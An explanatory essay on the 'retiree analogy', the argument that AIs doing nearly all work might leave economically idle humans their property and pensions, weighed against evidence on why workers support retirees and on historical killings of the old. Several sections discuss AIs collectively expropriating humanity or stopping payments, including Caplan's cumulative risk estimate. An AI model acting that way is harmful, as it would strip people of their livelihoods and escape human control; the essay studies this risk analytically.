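# Humans as Retirees in an AI Economy

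## What does it mean to call humans retirees in an AI economy?

The retiree analogy is an argument about how AIs would treat humans in an economy where AIs did nearly all the work. Retired people produce little or nothing that others pay for, and the working population could easily overpower them. Yet workers let retirees keep their savings and pay the taxes or contributions that fund their pensions. Some economists and writers, especially the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, argue that AIs could come to treat idle humans in much the same way. Critics reply that retirees have protections that humans would lack among AIs.

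### An economy that does not need human labour

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, described the scenario in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). For a few decades, AIs surpass humans in some ways and lag in others, so the two have to work together, and AIs become part of the human system of property rights. By about 2100, AIs do basically all the work, and humans live off the proceeds of the land and companies they own. Such humans are economically idle, meaning they produce nothing that others would pay for. The term covers a landlord with a thousand flats as well as a former driver with an empty bank account.

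Human wages fall in this scenario because no employer will pay a person more for a task than it costs to have an AI do it equally well. As long as an extra AI earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to build one. The most an employer will pay a person therefore falls towards the price of hardware and electricity, which may be less than a person needs for food and shelter. Matthew Barnett (2025) raised this possibility in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson compared human workers to horses, which are now worse than cars at almost every transport task. He said workers risk the same position once people can build more machines than they need.

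Some paid work might still survive. *What will remain for people to do* sets out three limits on automation. People may keep the tasks at which they are least inferior to machines (their comparative advantage), those for which customers prefer a human, and those that seem to call for a human's moral judgment. None of these limits guarantees a living wage. Comparative advantage leaves a person some task to do, but it pays only what the ceiling allows. And if only human customers insist on a human waiter, they have to pay the waiter out of their own assets or benefits, so the wage still depends on income that no human earned by working.

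Economies have not reached that point. Most people still got most of their income by selling their labour when *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) described the prospect of full automation.

*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) lists stock, patents and real estate as assets people could live on instead. Hanson thinks a robot-run economy might double roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years today, and that asset values should grow about as fast. Twelve doublings multiply a sum by 4,096, so a $10,000 holding that kept pace for a year would grow to about $41 million. People who own nothing would gain nothing from this rise in asset values, and Hanson warns that humans without sufficient assets, insurance or charity "could starve".

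Barnett and his co-authors expect the state to support those people. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first, and they expect it to keep rising as automation makes countries richer. They calculate that if American GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. This assumes that the government could still collect the taxes. The three run Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

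### How the analogy developed

Hanson was already using the comparison in 2009. He had asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live with, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He thought this was a mistake and offered a thought experiment. If you had to move to another country, you would look for one that valued your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, not one full of sickly and stupid people. If you were moving there to retire, you would no longer need it to value your skills, but the other requirements would remain. Hanson argued that humans facing vastly more capable robots are in the retiree's position, so they should want robots to respect property and need not care much what else the robots want. He added that the robots should keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves,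 a condition that recurs in all his later versions.

Three years later he applied the idea to the philosopher David Chalmers's worry that machines far more intelligent than people might not treat humans well. Hanson replied that every ageing generation faces this problem, since the old lose capacity while the young gain it, and in the extreme the young could exterminate the old. Rich countries have mostly solved it. People save in their productive years, and strangers usually honour their claims on those savings, though crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation reduce them. For machines, he proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling contract law in general.

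The best-known statements of this idea date from 2016 and concern ems, or brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human minds. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a model that processes signals in the same way. The em would remember the person's past, talk like them and do their job. It would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, and its owner could copy it at will. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) concludes that trillions of ems would live in a few dense cities and earn wages near the cost of their hardware, while humans could earn no wages at all. Humans as a group would still be rich because they originally owned everything from which the em economy grew. Their total wealth would rise quickly, though their share of all wealth would fall.

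Hanson writes that there is "a reasonable hope" that ems might leave retired humanity in peace, "just as we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff." The abstract of his chapter on humans in the em era gives two reasons for present-day restraint. Killing retirees would threaten the stability of the legal, financial and political world on which everyone relies, and working people have many direct social ties to retirees. Hanson puts more weight on self-interest than most people do. In *Retiring Humans* he recounts a talk to about seventy retired people at his university's lifelong learning institute. They readily accepted the analogy, but many still thought that empathy alone keeps the young from killing them and taking their property.

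Hanson expected ems, or emulated human brains, within roughly a century and thought ordinary software would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems that now do paid work are ordinary software in his sense. This weakens the retiree analogy somewhat, because an em starts with a human's memories, friends and habits of obeying the law, while other AIs have to get any equivalents from training.

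By 2025, writers with no interest in ems were also making the comparison. Barnett and his co-authors predict that even a small amount of capital will probably be enough for "a comfortable retirement". The same year, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel focused on taxes rather than property, comparing AIs to working taxpayers and humans to senior citizens. He observed that an American on a six-figure salary gives up roughly a fifth of it to old people, most of them strangers. The taxpayer pays because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, not out of any special love for the old. Patel hoped that AIs with a stake in the existing system would support humans for the same reason.

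### Owned income and transferred income

Hanson and Patel describe different retirees. Hanson's lives on owned income, from assets such as shares, land or savings, while Patel's lives on transferred income, from taxes or contributions that workers pay. Most real pensioners have some of each, so the difference is easy to miss, but a threat to one kind of income need not affect the other.

Suppose a woman rents her field to a company run by AIs. She could lose that income if AIs seized the land or a legislature took it without fair payment. Both would be expropriation, the taking of property from owners without their consent or proper compensation. Even if she kept the field, her rent would buy less food if food prices rose faster than the rent. Her neighbour owns nothing that could be expropriated, but he lives on a state benefit that others must decide to renew with each budget. A vote to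 cut the benefit would ruin him, as would the departure of the AI firms whose taxes pay for it, and both could happen without anyone breaking the law.

Owned income goes to people who held assets before the AI economy took off. Transfers can reach everyone else, but only where a government is able and willing to tax the AI economy. Barnett and his co-authors acknowledge this limit when they call the danger of destitution small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". A farm labourer in a poor country that hosts no AI companies might have neither shares nor government transfers to live on, so the comparison with a Western pensioner would hardly apply to him.

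If humans own the AIs outright and the AIs own nothing, a tax on AI profits falls on human shareholders, and the people who live on the revenue depend on other humans. Barnett and his co-authors suggest something close to this when they compare future humanity with the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens collect minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in a 2016 debate with Hanson on the economics site Econlib. He wrote that humans in Hanson's scenario would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars.

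A shareholder in Caplan's sense directs the firm, though, while a retiree relies on the forbearance of people who run things without him. The retiree analogy matters when AIs hold property or power of their own and could together stop paying humans. Its defenders offer it as reassurance for that case, and it is unnecessary if AIs stay under full human control.

### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs as follows.

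1. AIs will do nearly all paid work, and humans will be economically idle, living on owned or transferred income.
2. Working people today could jointly take retirees' property and stop their pensions, and they rarely do either.
3. They hold back largely because taking from retirees would damage laws, markets and institutions that they need themselves, or because refusing to pay would cost them more than paying.
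4. AIs will depend on the same laws, markets and institutions, and will face similar costs if they defy them.
5. Therefore AIs will probably leave humans with their property and go on funding their benefits.

Premise 3 contains two mechanisms, Hanson's, which protects property, and Patel's, which protects transfers. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes an argument from precedent related to Hanson's, that everyone fears "he may be next" if expropriation becomes normal. A reader could accept one mechanism and reject the other. For instance, fear of setting a precedent for theft gives AIs no reason to vote for generous pensions, because legislatures already cut benefits through ordinary procedures.

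Most of the uncertainty is in premise 4. Hanson says ems may be reluctant to expropriate humans if they rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if they keep many direct social ties to humans. He does not claim that these conditions must hold. One of his policy recommendations in *The Age of Em* is to mix em and human institutions, which would be unnecessary if they were certain to mix anyway.

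Popular versions of the analogy also overstate its conclusion. Lenore Skenazy's column *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (2016), which reported on a live debate between Hanson and Caplan in New York, opened with a breezy version in which we don't kill off our retirees, so we shouldn't worry about the robots. Hanson had rejected that reading a few months earlier in a written exchange with Caplan, saying that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry".

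Caplan had argued to Hanson that even a small risk of expropriation adds up, because ems live through history very quickly. Suppose each em generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. The chance that humans keep their property through a hundred generations is then 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, which leaves the roughly 40 percent risk that Caplan gave for a single human year. He may have counted too many generations. At a thousand times human speed, a year holds a thousand years of em experience, or forty generations of twenty-five years each, and the risk is about 18 percent, which is still alarming for one year. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that the whole em era might last only a year or two and that he could say little about what came after it. Caplan's 0.5 percent is an illustration with no evidence behind it, but his point does not depend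 on the exact number. Humans among fast AIs would need their arrangement to last through millennia of AI experience, while human pensioners need theirs to last only a few decades.

Critics also argue that retirees have protections that humans might lack in an AI economy. Retirees vote, and politicians court them. They have children and grandchildren in the workforce who would resist if someone took their homes. They share a language, a moral upbringing and much of a way of life with the workers who support them. Those workers will also grow old, so if they strip pensioners of their income today, they set a precedent for their own old age. Humans might keep the vote for a time, but AIs would have no human parents, might share few human norms, and would never become elderly humans. Hanson conceded this last point in his own chapter, writing that "ems don't expect to become human". But he argued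 that after a subjective century or two of work, ems' minds also grow inflexible, younger ems outcompete them, and they retire to a slower existence in which they are vulnerable in much the same ways as humans.

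## Why do working people support those who have stopped working?

Old age is one of the largest government expenses. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, its members' governments spend 9.4 percent of GDP on it, or about 21 percent of their total spending. These figures stayed broadly stable between 2015 and 2023, but they exclude the United States and several other members that lack comparable accounts. Workers supply most of the money and outnumber the people who receive it.

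Workers do not use their numbers against the old, partly because of the protections that critics of the retiree analogy list. Workers expect to grow old, retirees vote, and the two groups share families and norms, including the belief that pensioners have earned their pensions. The young would also find it hard to organise against people who have spent a lifetime gathering money and influence, and property law protects owners of any age.

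Some of these reasons apply to transferred income and others to owned income. A worker who wants a pension of her own has a reason to keep the pension system going, but that doesn't explain why she respects a retired landlord's title to his flats.

### Expecting to grow old

The economist Paul Samuelson published the standard account of the first motive in 1958. His overlapping-generations model describes an economy in which workers support the old and later receive support from younger workers. The Economist (2017) retells it with an island story it credits to the economist Laurence Kotlikoff. Only the young can climb the island's tall cacao trees, the fruit rots too quickly to save, and the old have nothing to trade for it. The old eat only if the young feed them, and the young do so on the understanding that the next generation will feed them in turn.

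A small example shows what the islanders gain. Suppose each person works for one period, producing 10 units of fruit, and is retired for one, producing none. Their satisfaction in each period is the square root of the number of units they eat, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

- A worker who keeps everything gets √10 + √0 = 3.16 over a lifetime.
- A worker who gives away 5 units and later receives 5 gets √5 + √5 = 4.47.

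People are better off in the second case, even though the island doesn't grow more fruit, because five units help someone with nothing to eat far more than they help someone who already has five.

An individual could do better still by keeping all 10 units and accepting 5 in old age, which yields 5.40. The custom therefore needs a rule, such as refusing support to anyone who refused to pay. Under that rule, a worker compares √10 for keeping everything with √5 + p√5 for paying, where p is the chance of living to collect. Paying is better when 1 + p is greater than √2, or when p is above about 41 percent. A smaller payment lowers this threshold. If the custom requires 1 unit instead of 5, the worker compares √10 with √9 + p, and paying is better once p passes about 16 percent. People who doubt that they will ever collect can therefore still have reason to keep up a modest pension.

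In rich countries, most young workers will live long enough to retire, so survival is not the main uncertainty in p. But p also has to include the chance that the next generation will pay, and the model assumes they will.

It also assumes that nobody can save. Samuelson ruled out all durable goods, including machines and houses, and asked whether people could provide for retirement by lending instead. *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics* (Lee, 2019) explains why lending works badly. Samuelson's people live through two working ages and one retired age. A worker who lends to a retiree will not be repaid, because the retiree will be dead when the loan falls due. An older worker can lend to a younger one and collect on retiring, but younger workers earn wages of their own and have little need to borrow, so they do so only at a negative interest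 rate, repaying less than they received. As a result, people consume a great deal in youth and very little in old age.

Weil (2008), in *Overlapping Generations*, stresses that the market in Samuelson's model fails even though it has none of the usual distortions, which is strange by textbook standards. Samuelson's remedy was what he called a "Hobbes-Rousseau social contract", in which the young support the aged in return for a promise of later support from people not yet born.

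The chain of generations must also have no known end. If the islanders knew which generation would be the last, its members would know that nobody would feed them in old age, so they would have no reason to feed the old. The generation before them would foresee this and stop giving too, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end does less damage because each generation can still think another will probably follow.

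Workers who support retirees get more back in their own retirement when the economy grows. The Economist gives the example of a country where the population grows by 1 percent a year and income per person by 4 percent. If the pension system takes a constant share of wages, each generation earns a return of about 5 percent a year on what it paid in. Ageing lowers that return. According to the OECD's *Executive summary* of its 2025 pensions report, member countries had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000. They have 33 now and are projected to have 52 in 2050. If each person of working age gave up one unit of income, each older person would get about 4.5 units in 2000, 3 today and 1.9 in 2050.

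In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) tested whether people reason this way when money is at stake, using 77 people recruited at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Players formed a virtual line, and each chose once whether to share or keep, though the experimenters labelled the options only A and B. A player who shared earned 50 guilders if the next player also shared and 15 if the next player kept. A player who kept earned 70 if the next player shared and 30 otherwise. After each turn there was a 90 percent chance that the line would continue. Everyone could see all earlier choices, so a player could reward a predecessor who shared and punish one who kept.

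Players rarely used that power, sharing in only 5 of 31 choices (16 percent). The researchers also asked each person to write down a plan for every situation that might arise, and 28 of 39 planned to keep the money whatever anyone else did.

The researchers gave a second group advice from an earlier participant to share if everyone so far had shared and otherwise keep the money. Each player does best by following this rule if all the others do. Sharing rose to 11 of 30 choices, or 37 percent, but 16 of the 38 people still planned to keep the money in every case. When the researchers ran the second group's written plans against one another in a simulation, sharing began at 37 percent and fell to 7 percent among later players. The rule was so strict that one selfish player was enough to end cooperation among all the players who followed it.

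A milder rule, under which each player copies the one before, fails for a different reason. If a player's predecessor kept the money, she is supposed to keep it too, as a punishment. But the next player will then copy her, which punishes her for punishing, so she would earn more by sharing and letting the offender off. To work, a rule must distinguish players who keep the money out of greed from those who keep it to punish greed. Two of the 77 participants worked out a rule like this themselves.

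Public pension systems keep written records, so someone who never paid in usually gets less without anyone having to punish them. *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) reports that 130 of 139 countries tied a person's pension to past wages, and that nearly 97 percent of countries financed pensions with a special payroll tax. Because the tax is compulsory, the 16 people in Tilburg who meant to keep everything could not have broken a real pension system. Their employers would have deducted the contribution before paying them.

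The prospect of old age gives workers a reason to want a system that supports retirees, but it leads few of them to pay voluntarily. Those who do give voluntarily may have other motives. In *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, players gave fairly large sums to the previous generation, and it made little difference whether later players could see this and reward them.

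The chance to save weakens the motive further. If a worker on the island could plant a cacao fruit and own the tree, she could rent it to young climbers in her old age and would no longer need their goodwill. In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997), players who were given a way to save gradually stopped making transfers to the old. A worker who expects to live on her own shares has less reason to pay for other people's pensions and more reason to want the law to protect what old people own.

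### Votes

A parliament can change the pension rules at any time. In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning explained why a majority might still defend a pension system that gives the young a poor deal. According to Galasso's *The US Social Security*, Browning argued that voters treat their past contributions as a sunk cost and compare only what they still have to pay with what they will receive.

Suppose everyone pays 1 unit a year from age 20 to 65, draws 2.25 units a year from 65 to 85 and then dies. With equal numbers at every age, the accounts balance, since 45 age groups pay in 45 units and 20 age groups take out 45. A 20-year-old will pay 45 units and receive 45, a return of zero. A 45-year-old will pay only 20 more units and receive the same 45, a return of about 4.1 percent a year. A 65-year-old has nothing left to pay. If half the voters are over 45 and ordinary savings earn 3 percent,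 a majority gains by keeping the system and votes for it, although everyone now starting work would be better off without it.

Older people also vote at higher rates than the young in most rich democracies, which raises the age of the deciding voter. Poorer workers may support pensions too. *A Positive Theory of Social Security* describes voters who care a little about their parents and children and who can repeal any law they inherit. In that model, pensions are larger where more people are old. They are also larger where incomes are more unequal, because poorer workers lose little from a tax that falls mainly on the rich.

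These accounts explain how pensions win a majority, but support for them has often extended well beyond a majority. *Social Security Survival*, a 1983 essay on the American system, asks why young people did not oppose the system when they could probably have earned more by saving privately. Under Browning's argument, 20-year-olds have no reason to accept it.

If pensions exist because the old can vote for them, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2002) tested this in *Social Security and Democracy*, using data from 1960 to 1990 and case studies from southern Europe and South America. After accounting for a country's income and the age of its population, they found that democracy had almost no effect on pension spending. If anything, democracies spent slightly less of their GDP on pensions and raised that spending a little more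 slowly. By the late 1990s, at least 166 countries had some kind of public pension, including many where elections didn't determine who governed.

This is strong evidence against the view that pensions depend on voting alone, but retirees could still have political power of another kind. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003) argue that they do, because retired people are single-minded. A working teacher has to divide her political effort between the interests of teachers and those of her age group. A retired teacher can put all of her effort into pensions, and she has more free time. This could give retirees influence even without elections, since a dictator might also prefer not to provoke such a large group.

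Workers may also benefit from the pensions they fund. In the 1990s nearly every pension system in the world paid smaller pensions to people who kept earning, and Spain and Belgium paid no public pension to anyone earning wages. One explanation is that pensions pay older workers to give up their jobs to younger, more productive ones. Other theories treat public pensions as insurance, or as a substitute for the family, in which parents once invested in their children and the children later looked after them. Under any of these theories, a dictatorship has as much reason to run a pension system as a democracy, which fits what Mulligan and his colleagues found.

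Public pensions are projected to fall behind the economy as populations age. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* shows average spending across 32 countries rising from 8.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 10.0 percent in 2050. Spending would thus grow by about 14 percent as a share of GDP, while the number of older people per person of working age should grow by more than half. Public pension spending per older person would therefore fall by roughly a quarter relative to output per person of working age. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover slightly different countries, and some of the fall may come from people retiring later. Still, it suggests that governments can cut pensions substantially relative to output even as older people become a larger share of the electorate.

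### Family ties

Most people would help their own parents before a stranger, and the obvious reason is affection. Relatives may also give because they get something back, and economists have tried to separate the two motives, which can lead to different behaviour. A parent moved purely by affection gives most to the child who needs it most, but one who is partly paying for visits and help around the house may have to offer more to a child with a well-paid job, whose time is worth more.

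*Is it true love?* applies this distinction to data from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, comparing the money parents gave their children with the time children gave their parents. The data did not fit pure altruism in either direction, and exchange fitted better in both. Affection is therefore not the only motive, though it can still be one, since a daughter can love her father and also visit more often because he helps with the rent.

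Exchange within families matters for the retiree analogy because old people often have something to give. Lee uses data from many countries to compare the average age at which people earn with the average age at which they consume. In most poor and middle-income countries, income flows on balance from older people to younger ones, partly because these countries have many children. The direction has reversed in only about half a dozen rich countries. In hunter-gatherer groups, old people keep working and the transfers go to children. Societies in which large numbers of healthy people live for decades on what younger people produce are recent and unusual, so the analogy rests on less experience than one might assume, given how familiar pensioners are.

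Family feeling cannot directly explain why workers pay for other people's parents. Pension formulas usually depend on past wages, so a retiree with no children can draw as much as one with five. A worker may still support the system for her family's sake, because a pension for her mother saves her from having to find the money herself. If that were her only reason, one might expect state pensions to replace family support for the old. Güth, Offerman and colleagues tested this in *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, using an experiment with several "families" of players. When they raised the compulsory payments between families, players gave less to their children but did not cut their support for the old.

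### Who deserves support

People also help strangers from whom they expect nothing. Riedl, Schmeets and Werner (2025), in *Solidarity and Discrimination Within and Between Generations*, measured this with a large and varied sample of Dutch adults and teenagers. They paired participants anonymously and told them that each could win €80 or nothing, depending on luck. Before learning the result, participants decided how much they would give a young, a middle-aged and an old partner if they won and the partner got nothing. The researchers then paid out one pair in ten.

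On average, people promised €31 of the €80. Only 6.3 percent offered nothing to anyone. The averages by age were as follows.

| Age of giver | To a partner aged 16–34 | To a partner aged 35–64 | To a partner aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–34 | €33.33 | €27.98 | €29.74 |
| 35–64 | €30.27 | €32.30 | €34.31 |
| 65 or over | €27.47 | €27.39 | €35.90 |

Older partners did best overall, largely because older people strongly favoured one another. The young also favoured their own group, but less strongly. The middle-aged gave most to the old, but almost all of that preference came from people between 50 and 64. Middle-aged people under 50 showed no clear preference between age groups. People seem to be most generous to the old when they are nearly old themselves, perhaps because they identify with them or are thinking of their own future.

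Participants also underestimated one another's generosity, expecting young partners to give about €18 on average when young people gave about €30. A worker who makes the same mistake about pensions will underestimate the chance that the next generation will pay, and may stop supporting an arrangement that would have lasted.

The experiment is a limited guide to pensions. Fewer than one in eight invited people completed it, although the results changed little when the researchers reweighted them to match the population. The sums were small, and nobody had to give up earned wages year after year. But the choices were related to opinions about real policy, as people who gave more were also more likely to prefer a pension scheme in which members share investment gains and losses.

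The losers in this game were blameless, and that probably matters. Riedl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's willingness to share depended on why someone was in need, particularly on whether the person was responsible or just unlucky. By this standard, pensioners seem to have a good claim to support, since nobody chooses to grow old and most of them have worked for decades. Generosity also varies with upbringing or circumstance. In experiments after German reunification, students from the former East shared less with losers than students from the West did.

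The design of pension systems suggests that societies treat the old as people with an earned claim, since help for the needy would go mainly to those with little money. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin examined the benefit formulas of 89 countries and found that only two took account of a retiree's income from sources other than work. In the others, a pensioner with a large share portfolio drew the same public pension as one with the same work history and no savings. Pensioners who had earned high wages usually drew more than those who had earned low wages.

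Besides a sense of desert, work incentives may help explain this pattern. *Why are More Redistributive Social Security Systems Smaller?* (Köthenbürger, Poutvaara and Profeta, 2005) starts from the observation that countries have larger pension systems where benefits follow past earnings more closely. If an extra hour of work also raises a person's future pension, contributions feel less like a tax and discourage work less, so voters who gain from the system are willing to support higher contribution rates. A simple voting model based on this idea accounted fairly well for differences among eight European countries. Under either explanation, these pensions depend on a history of paid work, so someone who had never had a job would have no claim to one.

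### Property law and the difficulty of ganging up

Respecting old people's property is different from giving them money. Their savings are protected mainly by rules that apply regardless of age. A share certificate gives an 80-year-old the same rights as a 30-year-old, and a bank honours both their deposits under the same contract. To take old people's savings by law, a parliament would first have to exclude them from rules that everyone else uses.

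Parliaments have the power to do that, but they have tended to do the opposite. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin note that the United States taxed retirement savings lightly and gave older people special exemptions from property and capital gains taxes. Savings inside government schemes have been less secure. Chile, Germany and Sweden all meant their first public pension systems to build up a fund large enough to cover promised pensions, but politicians soon abandoned the fund in each case. The United States planned a partial fund in 1935 and dropped the plan in 1939. Schemes with individual accounts also failed politically in Egypt and the Seychelles. Retirees in these countries may still have received pensions, but they came to depend on what later workers were willing to pay.

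The young can act together through elections and parliaments, but they are not a stable group. A law against everyone over 65 would almost immediately threaten 60-year-olds, who hold many of the senior posts in government and business. It would also hurt heirs, since much of what the old own will pass to their children. A 40-year-old who votes to seize retirees' houses may be giving up her own inheritance.

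Hanson gives practical reasons like these more weight than his retired audience did. In *Retiring Humans*, he writes that many in the audience also thought only empathy keeps Americans from invading Mexico and taking what Mexicans own. Mexico is a useful example because most Americans have no relatives there and will never become Mexican, and Mexicans cannot vote in American elections. But Mexico also has a government and an army, and Americans would die in an invasion. Retirees could not resist in that way, so peace with Mexico is weak evidence that they would be safe if their legal protection failed.

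The evidence supports Hanson's claim that empathy is not the whole explanation. Pensions follow wages more closely than they follow need, parents and children trade favours, and the players in Tilburg mostly kept their money when nobody made them share. But this does not show that empathy is weak, since more than nine in ten of the Dutch participants were willing to give money to a stranger when no law required it and no reward would follow. None of these researchers tested whether young people would take old people's property if they faced no legal consequences, so nobody has measured how much of their restraint comes from law and how much from conscience.

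The mix of reasons probably differs between pensions and private savings. Pensions depend on active support from workers. Self-interest, political pressure and a sense of fairness all encourage that support, but they haven't stopped governments from trimming what each pensioner gets. Savers depend less on goodwill, because the courts and banks that protect their savings also serve workers. People who can no longer work and have neither a pension nor savings must rely on family feeling and custom, which have sometimes failed them.

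## When have people who could not work been robbed or killed?

In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson acknowledged that retirees lose savings to taxation and inflation, and that empathy does not stop people from killing infants, the elderly and non-relatives in severe shortages. These cases show which protections failed when others had a reason to take from people who could not fight back.

### Killing the old in small societies

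In 1945 Leo Simmons published a survey of how 71 societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and subsistence farmers treated their old people. Anthony Glascock and other anthropologists later made similar surveys. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel 2005) reports that more than a third of the societies in these surveys hastened the deaths of old people by killing them, abandoning them or withholding food. The Union of International Associations' *Gerontocide* gives lower figures, from an unnamed comparison of about 95 societies. Thirteen killed the infirm old and nine abandoned them, a total of 23 percent if no society did both. These figures may be lower partly because they leave out withholding food.

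The surveys show that the practice was widespread, on several continents and in very different climates. Neither figure is a death rate, because a society in which one family left a dying grandmother behind during a famine could count the same as one that regularly killed its frail members.

Food was often the deciding factor. Miguel cites an account of the Amassalik Inuit of Greenland, who left decrepit old people on an ice floe when the group saw them as a burden. Frailty mattered as well as age. In *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies*, Shalinsky and Glascock used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographic reports, to study how communities justified such killings. They found that these communities had a norm against murder but came to regard a decrepit old person as an outsider who was no longer a complete social person, so killing him did not count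 as murder.

Societies tended to treat old people better when the old were still useful. *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen, 2024) converted Simmons's data into numerical indices. It found that good treatment of the old had a correlation of 0.43 with how much knowledge and advice they supplied, and of 0.38 with their direct contribution through work such as childcare, trading and farming. These correlations each account for only about 15 to 20 percent of the variation between societies, so usefulness was one influence among several. Elderly Navajo sold their knowledge of magic songs and charms. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari believed that ostrich eggs were too dangerous for anyone but elders to eat, which reserved the eggs for the elders. Many respected old people were therefore not economically idle, and their good treatment is weak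 evidence of how a society treats people who have nothing to offer.

Simmons also called property rights "lifesavers for the aged", because old people who had built up herds or land could live on them. Baker and Jacobsen's data give this claim little support, since their index of property rights, trade and currency had almost no correlation with good treatment (0.05). This does not show that property was useless to the old, because the index also measures trade and currency, and the sample is small and has many gaps. But the best-known survey only gives examples of owners who lived well, and does not show that ownership made old people safer in general.

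Most victims had family nearby. Simmons wrote in *Aging in Primitive Societies* that children had "ignored, neglected, or even exploited" their parents "time without end". Anthropologists whom Miguel cites found that a small group of close relatives usually decided whether to kill an old person. These relatives had a motive, because in a society without pensions they were the ones who had to share their food.

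### Witch killings in Tanzania

Miguel studied what happened to old women when incomes fell in 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district in western Tanzania, from 1992 to 2002. Village officials told his team when droughts, floods and murders had occurred, and recalled 65 killings of supposed witches and 68 other murders. Among the most recent witch-killing victims in each village, 96 percent were women, and their average age was about 58. Each year, a woman over 50 had about a 1 in 500 chance of being attacked or killed as a supposed witch.

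Drought or flooding struck a village about one year in six. Average income was only $197 a person, and extreme rainfall cut it by about a quarter. In those years the villages had twice as many witch killings as in other years, while the number of other murders did not change. Witch killings did not rise during epidemics, even though local people believe that witches cause disease as well as bad weather. This suggests that families were not simply looking for someone to blame. The main difference between epidemics and extreme rainfall is that epidemics did not reduce incomes.

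Extreme rainfall was associated with 0.085 extra witch killings per village per year, but this estimate fell to 0.056 and was no longer statistically significant when Miguel controlled for differences between years. Some of the worst weather, such as the floods of 1998, hit much of the district at once, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that happened that year.

Hanson's exception for "severe" shortage may be too narrow to cover these deaths. Even the poorest households could afford maize, and nearly half the killings took place between May and July, when new food was starting to come in. Miguel therefore doubts that families killed to avoid starving. A sharp loss of income seems to have been enough, at least where people already believed in witches. That belief was important, since other regions were also poor and prone to drought, but the Sukuma regions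 of western Tanzania had two-thirds of the country's reported witch killings with 12 percent of its population.

Several of the protections that retirees enjoy existed in Meatu but failed. Of the victims, 98 percent had relatives in the village and 87 percent lived with other people, but the killers were typically relatives. The victims also shared a language and religion with their killers. Murder and public accusations of witchcraft were illegal, but courts convicted only seven of the 1,622 people police arrested over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s. Witnesses were scarce, and many people thought the killers had done the community a service.

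Old women lacked political power. The village councils that hunted witches consisted of men, many of them elderly. Most wives had moved to their husband's village when they married, so they grew old far from their siblings and childhood friends. The killers could expect to grow old themselves, but a man had little reason to fear being killed as a witch. The prospect of old age restrains people only if they expect to end up in the same position as their victims.

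Miguel suggests paying old women a regular pension, which would make them an asset to their households. In South Africa's Northern Province, witch killings dropped sharply after the government introduced an old-age pension in the early 1990s. Much else changed in South Africa in those years, so the pension may not be the cause. If it was, it protected old women from their own families by giving those families a financial reason to keep them alive.

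### The Nazi murder of people with disabilities

In 1939 the German government set out to kill people in psychiatric hospitals and homes for the disabled, in an operation that became known as T4. Defenders of the retiree analogy can fairly object that Meatu was desperately poor and had weak courts, but Germany was an industrial country with a large civil service and a fifty-year-old public pension system. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4*, the Nazis considered these people a genetic threat and a financial burden. By their own count, T4 staff killed 70,273 patients with carbon monoxide at six centres between January 1940 and August 1941.

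Hohendorf (2016), in *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule*, traces the Nazis' financial argument for these killings to a 1920 book by the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche. Hoche complained about how much national wealth was spent caring for about 30,000 people he called "ballast existences", and thought society might one day accept killing those he considered mentally dead. The debate grew harsher during the economic hardship after the First World War, and again when governments cut hospital budgets.

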